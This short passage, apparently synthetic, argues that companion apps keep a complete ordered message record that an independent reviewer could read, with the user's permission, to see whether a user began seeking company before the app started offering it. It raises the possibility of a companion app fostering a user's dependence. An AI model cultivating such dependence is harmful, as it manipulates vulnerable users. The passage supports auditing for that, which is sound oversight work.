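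Companion apps can provide evidence that doctors rarely have, because they can store every message in order. A doctor can't observe every time a patient wants a drink. With the user's permission, an independent reviewer could read the messages to check whether she began asking for company before the app started offering it.
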